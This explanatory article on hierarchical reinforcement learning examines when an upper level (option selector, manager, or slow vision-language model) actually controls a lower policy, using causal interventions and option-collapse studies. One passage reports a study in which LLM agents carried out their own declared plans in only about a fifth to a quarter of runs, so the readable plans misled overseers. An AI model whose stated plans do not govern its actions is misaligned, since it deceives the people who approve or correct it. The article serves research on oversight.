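# Learned control hierarchies in which the upper level stops controlling the lower

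## How two-level learned control works

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act on two or more timescales. In the two-level case, an upper level issues commands, and a lower level turns each command into a series of elementary actions. The command can be the number of a routine, a position to reach, a vector of numbers or an English sentence. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), compares the lower level's skills to functions in a programming language, which a programmer can call without knowing how they work inside. A function call always runs the function, but training can leave a learned hierarchy in which the upper level keeps issuing commands that no longer affect the lower level's actions.

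### A robot in four rooms

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) includes a small example that illustrates the vocabulary. A robot moves on a grid of cells. Walls divide the grid into four rooms, and each room has two hallway cells leading out of it. The *state* is the cell where the robot stands. The *actions* are up, down, left and right. The robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If a wall blocks the move, the robot stays where it is.

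After each action the environment gives a number, the *reward*, which here is +1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Sutton and colleagues set γ to 0.9. A robot that reaches the goal cell in ten moves then has a return of 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, and one that needs fourteen moves has about 0.23, whereas without discounting the two returns would be equal.

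A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return the robot can expect from s if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The *advantage* of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so an action with a positive advantage has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state. These definitions assume the problem is *Markov*, meaning that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

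### Options

Crossing a building by choosing a direction in every cell takes many decisions, so Sutton and colleagues add *options*, courses of action that may last many steps. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, where I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is a sub-policy that picks actions while the option runs, and β is a *termination function* that gives the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches a given state. The four rooms have eight hallway options, two per room. For the option that leads to a room's east hallway, I contains the room's cells and its other hallway, π follows a shortest path to the east hallway, and β is 0 inside the room and 1 everywhere else, including the hallways.

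A *policy over options*, written μ, is the upper level. The usual way of running the two levels together goes by the name *call-and-return*:

1. The robot stands in the upper-left room. From the options that may start there, μ picks one, say "east hallway".
2. The sub-policy of that option picks an action, say right. The robot moves right, or slips.
3. In the new cell, β gives the probability of stopping. Inside the room it is 0, so the sub-policy picks again. The upper level has no part in this step, however badly the robot slipped.
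4. The robot reaches the hallway, where β is 1. The option ends and μ picks the next one.

The definitions of value and advantage apply unchanged to options. Suppose that from the upper-left room the east option leads to a return of 0.35 and the south option to 0.23. If μ picks each with probability 0.5, the value of the state is 0.29, and the advantages are +0.06 and −0.06. If μ always picks east, the value rises to 0.35, the advantage of east is zero, and that of south is −0.12. No option can have a positive advantage when the upper level already picks the best one.

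An ordinary action is also an option that lasts a single step, because β is 1 in every state. A command can change the next action even when the state is the same. Sutton and colleagues give the example of picking up an object and putting it down. The arm may pass through the same position in both, and the running option determines which way it moves next.

The hallway options can speed up planning. Value iteration computes values by sweeping over all the states repeatedly. With single actions, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one cell per sweep, but with the hallway options every cell in the four rooms had an accurate value after two sweeps. This case was favourable because the goal was itself a hallway. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the planner needed the single actions as well, because the hallway options only take the robot to hallways.

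In these experiments the researchers wrote the options by hand. Later methods learn μ, π and β together from reward. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) observes that options learned this way tend to degenerate into either one option that does the whole task or a new choice of option at every step.

### Managers and workers

The second design replaces the menu of routines with a goal. The upper level, or *manager*, names a result, and a single lower level, the *worker*, learns to bring about any result the manager names. The idea goes back to Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, which used a hierarchy of managers for a maze, each in charge of a quarter of the region belonging to the manager above it. Its central rule was *reward hiding*. A worker earns its reward for doing what its manager asked, whether or not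 that helped with the overall task, and earns nothing if it succeeds by luck while doing something else. A second rule, *information hiding*, lets a manager see the maze only as finely as its own choices require. In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system started out slower than ordinary one-level learning, because many early moves carried out no command, but it later overtook it.

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give the scheme in its plainest modern form, in an agent they name HIRO. Every c steps the manager issues a goal g, a desired change in the state. Put into the four rooms, the goal might be "five cells east". Between the manager's decisions a fixed rule updates the goal so that the target stays put while the robot moves:

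g′ = s + g − s′

After one successful step the goal is "four cells east". The worker's *intrinsic reward*, which comes from inside the agent and has nothing to do with the task, is the negative distance that remains:

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

The worker gets a reward of −4 after the first step and 0 when it reaches the goal five cells east. The manager learns from the task reward summed over its c steps, so only the manager's reward depends on whether going five cells east was a good choice.

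FeUdal Networks relax both parts of this scheme. The goal is a direction in an internal representation of the state, and the intrinsic reward measures how closely the actual movement lines up with it. The manager issues a new goal at every step, but the worker receives the sum of the most recent ones, so the command changes smoothly. The worker is trained on the task return plus α times the intrinsic return, where the designers choose α. Vezhnevets and colleagues stop the worker's learning signal from flowing back into the manager because, they argue, the goals would otherwise lose their meaning as goals and become ordinary internal variables.

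### Sentences and latent vectors

Robot builders arrived at the same two-level structure by a different route. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot policy that maps camera images and a language instruction to actions. Large VLAs are slow. *OpenHelix* (2025) cites RT-2, whose 55-billion-parameter version produced one to three actions per second, compared with about fifty for a traditional lightweight policy. One remedy is to run a large model at its own slower rate and use a small model to control the robot's movements.

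In some of these systems the command is a sentence. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes Hi Robot, in which a vision-language model (a network that takes in images and text) chooses the next step of the task and a low-level policy carries it out. In a *dual-system VLA* (vision-language-action model) the command is a latent vector, a list of numbers that a slow model computes and a fast one takes as input. Nobody specifies what the numbers should mean. Figure AI's *Helix*, a model for humanoid robots, has a slow part of 7 billion parameters that condenses the scene and the spoken or written instruction into one such vector. According to Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, a secondary summary of the model, the slow part runs 7 to 9 times a second and the fast part 200 times, or about 22 to 29 actions per command. *GR00T N1* (2025) has the same two parts in a model of 2.2 billion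 parameters, and its developers train both together.

*Fast-in-Slow* (2025) distinguishes synchronous dual systems, whose two parts run in step, from asynchronous ones, whose parts each run at their own rate. In an asynchronous system, the fast model acts on an outdated command if the slow model updates rarely, but frequent updates remove most of the saving in computation. *UniFS* (2026) treats this trade-off as the basic dilemma of the design. A common way to reduce the problem is to give the fast model its own sensory input. In *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the fast module combines the latest latent vector from the slow model with live camera images and readings from the robot's joints. This keeps the motion accurate, but the images also give the fast module much of what it needs to act without the command.

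| Form | What the command is | Who may change it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | The index of an option | The policy over options, once β has ended the current option | Variable, anywhere from every step to once per episode |
| Manager and worker | A state to reach or a direction to move in | The manager | Every c steps in HIRO; every step, with smoothing, in FeUdal Networks |
| Robot policy with a sentence | An instruction for the next step of the task | A person or a vision-language model | At each new step of the task |
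| Robot policy with a latent vector | A list of numbers | The slow vision-language model | At each pass of the slow model, 7 to 9 times a second in Helix |

### Why return alone does not require a hierarchy

One might expect that if a hierarchy is useful, training for return will preserve it. There is a simple argument against this.

Let V*(s) be the highest expected return that any behaviour can achieve from state s. In each cell the robot can take whichever action maximises

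r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

that is, the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The problem is Markov, so nothing about how the robot came to be in that cell can alter these terms, and that includes which option it was following. A one-level policy that makes this choice afresh at every step therefore achieves V* everywhere. A hierarchy also ends up producing one action per step, and no way of producing actions beats V*. The most it can do is tie. Sutton and colleagues concede the point in passing, remarking that one can do "just as well with primitive actions", and Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, add that this is why it has been so hard to state in theory what options are good for.

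A hierarchy often performs worse than the best policy without one. Sutton and colleagues built a robot navigation task with seven landmarks and one option for travelling to each. The best route that ran every option to its end took 600 steps, while the best possible route took 425. When they let the robot drop an option whenever the upper level valued a fresh choice more highly (Q(s, o) < V(s)), it arrived in 474. They also proved that this kind of interruption never lowers the expected return. In the extreme case, the robot reconsiders at every step and never commits to an option. They point out that the options are still useful then, because they made the values quick to compute. A hierarchy can therefore speed up learning or planning a great deal and still have no control over behaviour afterwards, which seems to me the easiest thing to miss about hierarchies.

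In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues studied four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate or push blocks. One-level agents had made almost no progress on these tasks, while hierarchical agents had done well. The researchers varied the features of the hierarchy separately and attributed most of its benefit to better exploration, because the hierarchical agents tried more useful things during training. One-level agents performed competitively when they used exploration methods modeled on the hierarchy. These results fit the theory, though they come from only four tasks with one simulated body.

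This argument assumes that the robot observes the full state. A camera does not show what is behind a wall, and a command that stays in force can carry information that the current image lacks. When the robot does observe the full state, something other than return has to sustain the division of labour. The architecture can impose it, as in HIRO, where the manager can set a new goal only every c steps. An added objective can encourage it, as the worker's intrinsic reward does. Limited computation can also favour it. Harb and colleagues build on this last possibility. Deciding what to do next takes more computation than continuing with an option, so an agent that has to limit how often it decides has a reason to stick with one. The dual-system robots divide their labour for much the same reason.

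People also want to use the upper level to oversee what an agent does. Joint torques are hard for a person to read, while "reach the stairs" followed by "descend to the first floor" is easy, and Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could follow an agent's decisions at that level and correct them. But inspecting or vetoing commands is useful only to the extent that the commands determine what the robot does. If the lower level would go to the south hallway whatever the command was, an operator who approves "east hallway" has no effect on where the robot goes.

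## What it means for the upper level to have control

The upper level controls the lower level to the extent that changing the command by hand, with the state held fixed, changes what the lower level does. The operator who approved "east hallway" could test this by sending "south hallway" from the same cell and watching where the robot went. If the robot went to the same hallway either way, the command had no influence in that cell.

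According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, some philosophical theories take causal relationships to be ones that people could exploit for manipulation and control, so that if C causes E, changing C in the right way would change E. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, conclude that, in practice, measuring a causal effect requires perturbing the source.

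In symbols, take a state s and two commands g and g′, and compare

P(τ | s, do(g)) with P(τ | s, do(g′))

where τ is the lower level's behaviour for as long as the command would normally stay in force. The notation do(g), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the command to g, as opposed to noticing that the upper level happened to send g. If the two distributions are the same for every pair of commands, the upper level has no control in state s.

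The state has to be held fixed when measuring the upper level's control, because averaging over states can hide an influence completely. Suppose a worker in state L or R receives the command "match" or "cross". On "match" it goes to the side the state names, and on "cross" it goes to the other side. If both states are equally common, the worker goes left half the time on either command. The command therefore seems to have no effect when averaged over states, even though changing it reverses the action in each state. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, reject several common measures of causal strength because of an example with this structure.

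### Three conditions

The operator's check tests only how the worker responds to a command from outside. Three conditions must hold for the upper level to direct behaviour in ordinary operation, and each can fail while the other two still hold.

*Command variation* is how much the upper level's commands differ across situations. A manager that sends "five cells east" from everywhere in the building has no command variation, so it isn't choosing between commands. *Worker response* is how much the lower level's behaviour changes when only the command changes. *Command persistence* is how long a command lasts before the upper level chooses again.

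For options, a formula in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) makes persistence precise. If o⁻ is the option that was running a moment ago, the probability that option o runs next is

π_step(o | o⁻, s) = β(s, o⁻) π(o | o⁻, s) + (1 − β(s, o⁻)) · 1[o = o⁻]

Here π is the upper level's policy, and 1[o = o⁻] equals 1 if o is the old option and 0 otherwise, so the last term is the chance that the old option continues without a new choice. If β is 0.1 in every state, a choice lasts ten steps on average. If β is 1 everywhere, the last term is zero and every choice lasts one step. The upper level may still pick the same option many times in a row, but then the option continues only because the upper level keeps picking it. If β is 0 everywhere, the upper level chooses once and makes no more choices in the episode.

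| Degenerate form | Command variation | Worker response | Command persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option does the whole task | Lost | May survive in the unused options | Often the whole episode |
| The options are copies of one another | Present | Lost | Present |
| Options end after every step | Present | Present | Lost |
| The lower level ignores its command | Present | Lost | Present |

An upper level that always picks the same option may still have other useful options to switch to. If the options are copies of one another, switching between them does not change what the lower level does. The upper level's choice also has no effect when it has learned to specify whatever the lower level was about to do anyway.

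Research on communication between learning agents uses similar terms. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) defines *positive signaling* as a statistical dependence of an agent's messages on what it observes or does, and *positive listening* as a change in the receiving agent's behaviour caused by those messages. Positive signaling roughly corresponds to command variation, and positive listening roughly corresponds to worker response. Persistence has no counterpart because each message in the paper's games concerns a single round.

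The conditions have to hold in the same states. A manager could vary its commands only in open rooms, where the worker ignores them, and send the same command at every junction, where a different one would have changed the route. Variation and response would both look sufficient when averaged over all states, even though the manager's choice of command never affected what the worker did.

### Two agents with the same logs

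A small example shows why observation cannot replace intervention. The state is L or R with equal probability, the agent acts once, and it succeeds if its action matches the state. In agent A, the manager sends "l" in state L and "r" in state R, and the worker follows these commands. In agent B, the manager sends the same commands, but the worker ignores them and reads the state directly.

The logs of the two agents are identical. Half the entries read "state L, command l, went left, success" and the other half "state R, command r, went right, success". *Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. Between command and action it is 1 bit for both agents, because the two actions are equally likely and the command determines which one follows. Given the state, it is 0 bits for both, because the state alone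 determines the action. The first measure therefore suggests that the upper level has control in both agents, and the second suggests that it has control in neither.

Neither log contains the entry "state L, command r", which would distinguish agent A from agent B. Janzing and colleagues point out that observational data cannot show how a mechanism acts on combinations of causes that never occur. A researcher therefore has to produce the combination, for example by replacing the manager's commands with random ones. Agent A then goes the wrong way half the time, so its success falls to 50%, while agent B's stays at 100%.

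Janzing and colleagues discuss the same structure in general terms. If one cause is a copy of another, the mutual information between the copy and the effect, given the original, is zero however strongly the copy acts. Their own measure is the change in the distribution that would result from cutting the connection between cause and effect and feeding the open end random values in their usual proportions. It is 1 bit for agent A and 0 bits for agent B. The random values must not depend on the state. If the researcher drew them from the commands that the manager usually sends in each state, agent A would still receive "l" in state L and nothing would change.

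The same confusion arises with trained agents. Lowe and colleagues had two agents play games in which each agent's payoff depended on both agents' actions, and the agents could send each other messages before acting. When the payoffs changed every round, an agent's messages came to carry information about its own next action, with a mutual information of 0.202 in the smallest games. The figure was still 0.198 when the researchers trained agents whose messages were replaced with random ones before delivery, so that no message could influence anything. They traced the correlation to the network layers that the action and message outputs shared, and with separate networks it fell to 0.028. A manager and a worker that share layers could presumably show the same kind of correlation without the manager controlling the worker.

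Looking inside the network does not solve the problem. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), which examines robot policies, notes that even if researchers can decode information from a model, this does not show that the model uses it to guide action.

### Capacity and exercise

In a third agent, C, the manager always sends "l". The worker goes right if it receives "r" and otherwise follows the state. Since the manager never sends "r", the worker always follows the state and always succeeds.

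| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager sends | The state | The state | Always "l" |
| Worker | Obeys | Follows the state | Goes right on "r", otherwise follows the state |
| Information between command and action | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The same, given the state | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Success with the manager's own commands | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success with those commands shuffled across episodes | 50% | 100% | 100% |
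| Success with uniformly random commands | 50% | 100% | 75% |

Shuffling agent C's commands changes nothing, because every command is "l". Replacing them with uniformly random commands lowers success to 75%, because half the commands are then "r", which makes the worker go right, and going right is wrong in half of those cases. Agent C's manager therefore has at least some capacity to control its worker but never uses it. The capacity exists only in state L, where the two commands lead to different actions. In state R, the agent goes right on either command.

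Whether the upper level of agent C has control depends on why one asks. To explain why the agent went left yesterday, one needs to know whether the manager exercised control, and it contributed nothing to that choice. An operator who plans to step in needs to know whether the manager has the capacity to control the lower level.

Janzing and colleagues make the same distinction. For a cause that acts alone, they measure *factual* influence by mutual information and *potential* influence by *channel capacity*, the most information that any choice of inputs could send through the same mechanism. They prefer the factual measure, partly because sparse data make the effects of rare inputs hard to estimate. This is reasonable for someone studying a system from the outside, but an operator's emergency inputs are likely to be among the rare ones.

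Biologists have debated a case similar to agent C. Fruit fly cells can cut and rejoin the transcript of the DSCAM gene in 38,016 ways, each of which can lead to a different protein. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) proposed measuring how specifically a cause determines its effect by how much information interventions on the cause give about the effect. By this measure, the mechanism that cuts and rejoins the DSCAM transcript scores 15.2 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 38,016. The DNA scores 0 bits because the calculation assumes that all the neurons in a fly's brain carry the same sequence. Like agent C's command, the sequence never varies, although a different one could have produced different proteins.

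Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, objects that scores based on actual variation depend too heavily on the population studied. He also rejects counting every physically possible variation, because that would include bizarre interventions, such as changing the genetic code after each step of protein synthesis. He proposes counting the variation that biologically normal processes could produce. For a learned hierarchy, the natural counterpart is the set of commands that the upper level could plausibly send. This matters most for latent vectors, since a vector of arbitrary numbers may move a robot's arm even if no vector that the slow model would produce can steer it.

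Griffiths and colleagues show that their measure is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. Similarly, a statement about how much control an upper level has is incomplete without a list of the commands the researchers tried and how often they tried each one.

A deeper objection, from *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020), is that an intervention perturbs the system, so it is unclear how far the result describes the unperturbed system. Agent C is an example, since the 75% figure describes a situation that the agent never meets. This is a good reason to run both kinds of test. Shuffling the upper level's own commands stays closer to normal operation, though it creates new pairings of command and state, while using a wider set of commands shows what an operator could do.

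### Success, obedience and readable plans

The manager's control and the agent's return can vary independently. If agent A's manager always sent the wrong side, the agent's success would fall to 0%, but the manager would still have complete control. Agent B's success would be the same whatever its manager sent.

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures influence and usefulness separately in a robot system built for the purpose. A planner predicts waypoints, each with a target configuration for the robot, a gripper setting and a duration. An executor turns each waypoint into movements, but it also receives the planner's representation of the images and the instruction. The researchers held the images, instruction, state and random noise fixed and erased the target by setting it to the robot's current configuration. The actions changed by only 0.6% as much as they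 did when the executor drew new random noise. Erasing targets throughout whole tasks also had little effect on success in the system, which completed more than 90% of the long tasks in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation. The executor did respond measurably to the duration, so the planner had some control over how long a movement took but almost none over where it went. A single score for the whole command would have hidden this difference.

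Xie and colleagues also warn against relying on influence alone, because a model can be very sensitive to its waypoints and still fail the task. Their baseline had a high success rate even though its waypoints had almost no influence. They explain that when an executor can see the images and the instruction, ordinary training does not force it to use the plan.

VLAs that receive a plain instruction can behave much like agent B. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that all the VLAs it evaluated kept high success rates on LIBERO after the researchers removed the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained on images alone succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that also received instructions. This small difference shows that those tasks hardly require an instruction, but it doesn't show whether the second model followed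 the instructions it received. Testing that requires changing the instruction.

A drop in success when the command channel is removed is weaker evidence of control than it looks. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, note that the channel may have helped learning merely by adding capacity to the network.

How often the worker reaches its goals is also a poor measure of the manager's control. Agent B reaches every goal that its manager sets, because the manager only names places where the worker was going anyway. With random goals it would reach half of them, the same as by chance. A worker that always goes to the side opposite the command reaches none of its goals, but each command fully determines its action, so a manager could learn to steer it by commanding the opposite of the intended direction. The definition therefore measures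 influence, which is weaker than obedience. A human overseer also needs obedience, because someone who approves the command "left" expects the robot to go left.

A related risk is that people may read the upper level's commands and wrongly assume that the lower level follows them. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had large language models write a plan and then act on it through a generic loop that chose one action at a time. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the models carried out their declared steps in order in 21.5% to 27.4% of runs, depending on the model. They followed longer plans less often. Gemma-4-26B followed 49.6% of its plans with four or five steps and 4.8% of those with six or seven. All the plans were in plain language, but they would have misled a reader about most runs.

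Even in the runs where the agent's actions matched its plan, the match does not show that the plan controlled them. An agent with no plan would probably also find the mug, wash it and put it on the shelf in that order. A mismatch does not prove that the plan had no influence either, since an agent can skip one step and follow the rest. To test whether the plan influences the agent, researchers could give it a different plan for the same task and see whether its actions change.

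### Cases that strain the definition

An upper level that chooses again at every step can correct the lower level at any moment, and the worker still responds to its commands, but the upper level no longer operates on a slower timescale. Suppose the robot in the four rooms is walking east and an operator sets a single command to "south hallway". If options run until they end, the robot walks to the south hallway. If the upper level chooses again after each step, the robot moves one cell south, the upper level picks "east hallway" again, and the intervention only delays the robot by about two moves. To redirect the robot, the operator would have to override the upper level at every step. The interruption result of Sutton and colleagues showed that choosing more often can improve return, so losing persistence does not always hurt performance, but it does remove the commitment that made the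 commands useful to an overseer.

Another difficulty is a worker that rightly disobeys. A robot receives "descend to the first floor" while someone is standing on the stairs, and it waits. In that state "descend" and "wait" lead to the same behaviour, so the definition correctly implies that the upper level has no control over that choice. The designers removed control there on purpose, so more control is not always better. Unlike agent B, the robot still follows the command when the staircase is empty. Measuring the response state by state reveals this difference, but it cannot show whether a particular override was justified, because a worker that ignored "stop" would look the same.

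Xie and colleagues' repair to their executor reflects a similar concern. They gave the target a direct path into every layer of the executor but let it act only during part of the process that generates an action. During training they also added noise to the target and sometimes removed it, so that the executor kept responding to what it saw. With the new path, erasing the target lowered success on the long tasks by 7.4 percentage points. Success with the target in place rose from 91.0% to 96.2%, so in this system the executor could follow the plan more closely without losing its ability to react to the scene.

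Commands that matter only in rare states are harder to detect, because averages hide their influence. Suppose a robot walks a hundred steps through a building with a single fork on the way. For ninety-nine steps it follows the corridor whatever the command is, and at the fork the command decides whether it goes left or right. The command's average influence is 0.01 bits per step, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise, even though it determines where the robot ends up. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) points out that infrequent, highly influential events barely register in an averaged measure, and proposes measuring influence along individual sequences of events. An emergency stop is the extreme case, since it may matter once in thousands of hours. A test that samples a few dozen ordinary moments would probably miss both the fork and the emergency.

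## Collapse onto one option or onto copies of it

An agent that starts training with four options may end up with, in effect, only one. The upper level may choose the same option almost every time, or choose one that never ends and so make only one choice per episode. It may also keep choosing among all four options after they have learned the same sub-policy. The robot in the four rooms could take the same path in all three cases. An operator may still be able to redirect it by selecting a neglected option, but selecting a copy would not change its path. If the current option never ends, the operator would have to interrupt it before selecting another.

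Most of the evidence comes from the *option-critic* algorithm (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2017) and its descendants. Option-critic learns the options' sub-policies, termination functions and values together from return, and it lets every option start in every state. Klissarov and colleagues note in their survey that training with it can leave a single option running in all episodes, and they regard a general remedy as an open problem.

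### How one option takes over

Klissarov and Precup, in *Flexible Option Learning*, think the likely cause of collapse onto one option is a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the upper level is more likely to pick an option that training has already improved than one still close to its random starting point. For example, if the upper level picks the option with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random among all four options, it picks each of the other three only 2.5% of the time.

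1. At first all four options wander, and each has an estimated value of about 0.05. One of them happens to reach the goal early, and its estimate rises to 0.06.
2. The upper level now picks this option 92.5% of the time, which is the 90% plus a quarter of the random choices. Each of the others gets 2.5%.
3. Option-critic updates the sub-policy of the running option only. If all options run for about equally long, the leader gets 37 times as many updates as any other. Its sub-policy improves, and its value climbs to 0.30.
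4. When a random choice starts one of the others, it still wanders and does badly, which confirms its low estimate.

An option's early lead may be pure luck, but the termination function makes it harder to reverse. Option-critic raises the probability of ending an option wherever another has a higher estimated value. Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic*, argue that this suppresses the weaker option before the agent has explored it properly.

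The leading option gets no such push where it is already the best option, because its advantage there is zero and the update leaves its termination probability unchanged. It may run to the end of the episode or end often and start again each time, with the same return.

When one option dominates, the neglected options still differ from it. Klissarov and Precup plotted option-critic's sub-policies in the four rooms and found that the upper level selected one option much more often than the rest. In states where the upper level was unlikely to select an option, that option's actions did not seem to lead anywhere useful. If an operator selects a neglected option, the robot will therefore respond, but it may just wander.

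### Why well-trained options become alike

Giving the neglected options more training can make them copies of one another, because all of them learn from the same return. The best action in a cell does not depend on which option is running, so if every option can start anywhere and gets enough training everywhere, each learns to take that action.

Fully trained options can still differ where several actions are equally good. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, counted the cells where this happens in a four-room maze with the goal in the east doorway. In 65 of the 103 cells, two different moves shorten the path. Two perfect options could disagree in all 65 and still reach the goal in the same number of steps. For example, one could go right and then up while the other goes up and then right.

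Any other difference between the options must come from unfinished training or from something besides the shared return. This makes collapse hard to repair, because the unused options are useless without more training, and more training on the same return removes the differences between the options.

### Measuring use and difference

A common summary of option use is the *effective number of options*, the exponential of the entropy of usage:

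N = exp(−Σ p(o) ln p(o))

where p(o) is the share of the time that option o is in use. Suppose four options have shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The first contributes 0.030 to the sum and each of the others 0.046, for a total of 0.168, and exp(0.168) is about 1.2. The agent has four options but uses them about as unevenly as if it had 1.2.

Random exploration inflates the figure. The shares in the example above, 92.5% for one option and 2.5% for each of the other three, give 1.4 even though the upper level always prefers the same option. Pooling episodes can inflate it further. If each episode uses only one option, but the option differs between episodes, the pooled figure can be 4.

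The larger problem is that the formula contains nothing about behaviour. Four identical options in equal use score a perfect 4, and choosing among them changes nothing. A second measure has to compare the sub-policies in the same state. Klissarov and Precup use the *information radius*. With equal weight on each option, it is

R(s) = H(average of the sub-policies in s) − average of H(each sub-policy in s)

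where H is the entropy of a distribution over actions, in bits. It equals the mutual information between option and next action when someone sets the option at random in state s, so it measures worker response over a single step.

| Four options | Effective number | Information radius in a state |
|---|---|---|
| Each always takes a different action; equal use | 4 | 2 bits |
| Each always takes a different action; one has 97% of the use | 1.2 | 2 bits |
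| Identical sub-policies; equal use | 4 | 0 bits |
| Identical sub-policies; one has 97% of the use | 1.2 | 0 bits |

Comparing options by a single step can overstate or understate how much they differ. Going right and then up starts differently from going up and then right but leaves the robot in the same place, while a slight preference for one direction can carry it into another room after twenty steps. *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning* (2023) compares outcomes instead. In a maze task, the researchers ran each option 1,000 times from each of 1,000 sampled states, for 20 steps per run, and recorded which of four buttons the agent reached first. Within a state, the option accounted for 0.36 of the 0.87 units of entropy in the outcome, or about 41%. When they pooled the states, it accounted for only 0.19 of 1.31, or about 15%. The options did different things in different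 places, so pooling hid much of their effect.

### An option that never ends

Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, trained option-critic with four options to steer a simulated robot across a four-room maze. They varied a setting that favors longer-running options, from 0 to 0.1, with five runs at each value. At 0.01, options lasted 5.0 steps on average and the shortest path took 32.0 steps. At 0.08, options lasted 45.3 steps on average and the shortest path took 50.4, so the average option lasted nearly as long as the whole route.

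They also show the route of a degenerate agent, with every position coloured for the same option, and describe that option as never terminating. The picture alone cannot establish this, because it would look the same if the upper level picked that option again at every step. Their measure of option length has the same weakness, since it counts the steps until the option ends and a different one starts. Counting the upper level's choices would separate the two cases.

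The longer path need not come from the loss of the hierarchy, since PPO, a standard one-level algorithm, found a path of 29.4 steps in the maze. PPO's network was about fifty times larger, so a single small sub-policy may have lacked capacity. Training time is another likely cause. The runs at the 0.08 setting used up their limit of 500,000 steps, while those at 0.01 converged in about 113,000. Collapse in these runs seems to have come with slow or incomplete learning, which could lengthen the path by itself.

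### What the remedies restore

The most direct remedy is to reward equal use. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) describes a model that learns options from recorded behaviour. The model sometimes got stuck using too few options, so the researchers added a term for the entropy of option use within each recording, which is the logarithm of the effective number of options. Equal use maximizes this term even if the options are four copies of the same one. Any difference between the options has to come from the rest of the objective, which rewards the model for reproducing the recordings.

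**Updating every option.** Klissarov and Precup address the rich-get-richer effect by changing the update step. After each action, their method updates every option in proportion to its probability of running at that step (π_step, introduced with command persistence). A neglected option now learns a little from most steps instead of a lot from a few, so the early lead depends less on luck. The neglected option's average share of the learning is still small, because its updates are weighted by its probability of being picked.

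In the four-rooms maze, over 50 runs, the method reached option-critic's performance in about half as many episodes, and its options divided the maze between them. But updating all options at every step made them more alike, and their information radius fell clearly below option-critic's. Updating all of them only some of the time raised it again. In Mountain Car, a task of driving a car up a hill, the researchers found no clear relation between how often all options were updated and the information radius.

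Their most convincing example is a simulated four-legged robot that first learned to walk forward and then had to get around walls. One option walked forward and the other went around the walls, a difference that an operator could use. But option lengths varied widely over ten runs, and the researchers say degenerate solutions still appeared with some random seeds and learning rates.

**Paying for difference.** Kamat and Precup add a bonus to the reward:

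r′ = (1 − τ) r + τ · H(π₁; π₂)

where τ sets the weight of the bonus and H(π₁; π₂) is the cross-entropy between the action distributions of two options in the same state. Because it compares the options in the same state, the bonus comes closer to worker response than usage does. But cross-entropy is the sum of two things: how random one option is, and how far the other departs from it. Two identical options that choose evenly among four actions have a cross-entropy of ln 4, about 1.39. If both always take the same action, it is 0. Identical options can therefore raise the bonus by becoming more random together.

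The bonus improved returns on simulated walking and running tasks, yet one option still came to dominate. In the two-legged walker task, performance eventually dropped, which Kamat and Precup attribute to noisy value estimates that sometimes led the upper level to select the weaker option. They then also replaced the termination rule. The new rule encourages options to end in states where the two differ more than usual, so that the upper level chooses between them where the choice matters. Over 20 runs, both options stayed in use, whereas option-critic came to rely on one.

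Their activity plots count the steps each option ran for, so two copies of one option could produce the same plots. A T-shaped maze gives better evidence. There the options ended in the corridor before the junction, while the agent could still reach either goal, and a single option then took it to the chosen goal. An upper level should decide at that point, but a recorded route does not show where the other option would have gone. Testing that would require forcing the other option at the junction.

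Pushing options apart can also cost accuracy. *Discovering hierarchies using Imitation Learning from hierarchy aware policies* (2018) reports a method that inferred options from expert demonstrations and produced several very similar ones. The researchers added a reward for the KL divergence between options, another measure of how far apart two distributions are:

| Weight on difference | Median steps per option | Error |
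|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.18 | 0.368 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.44 |
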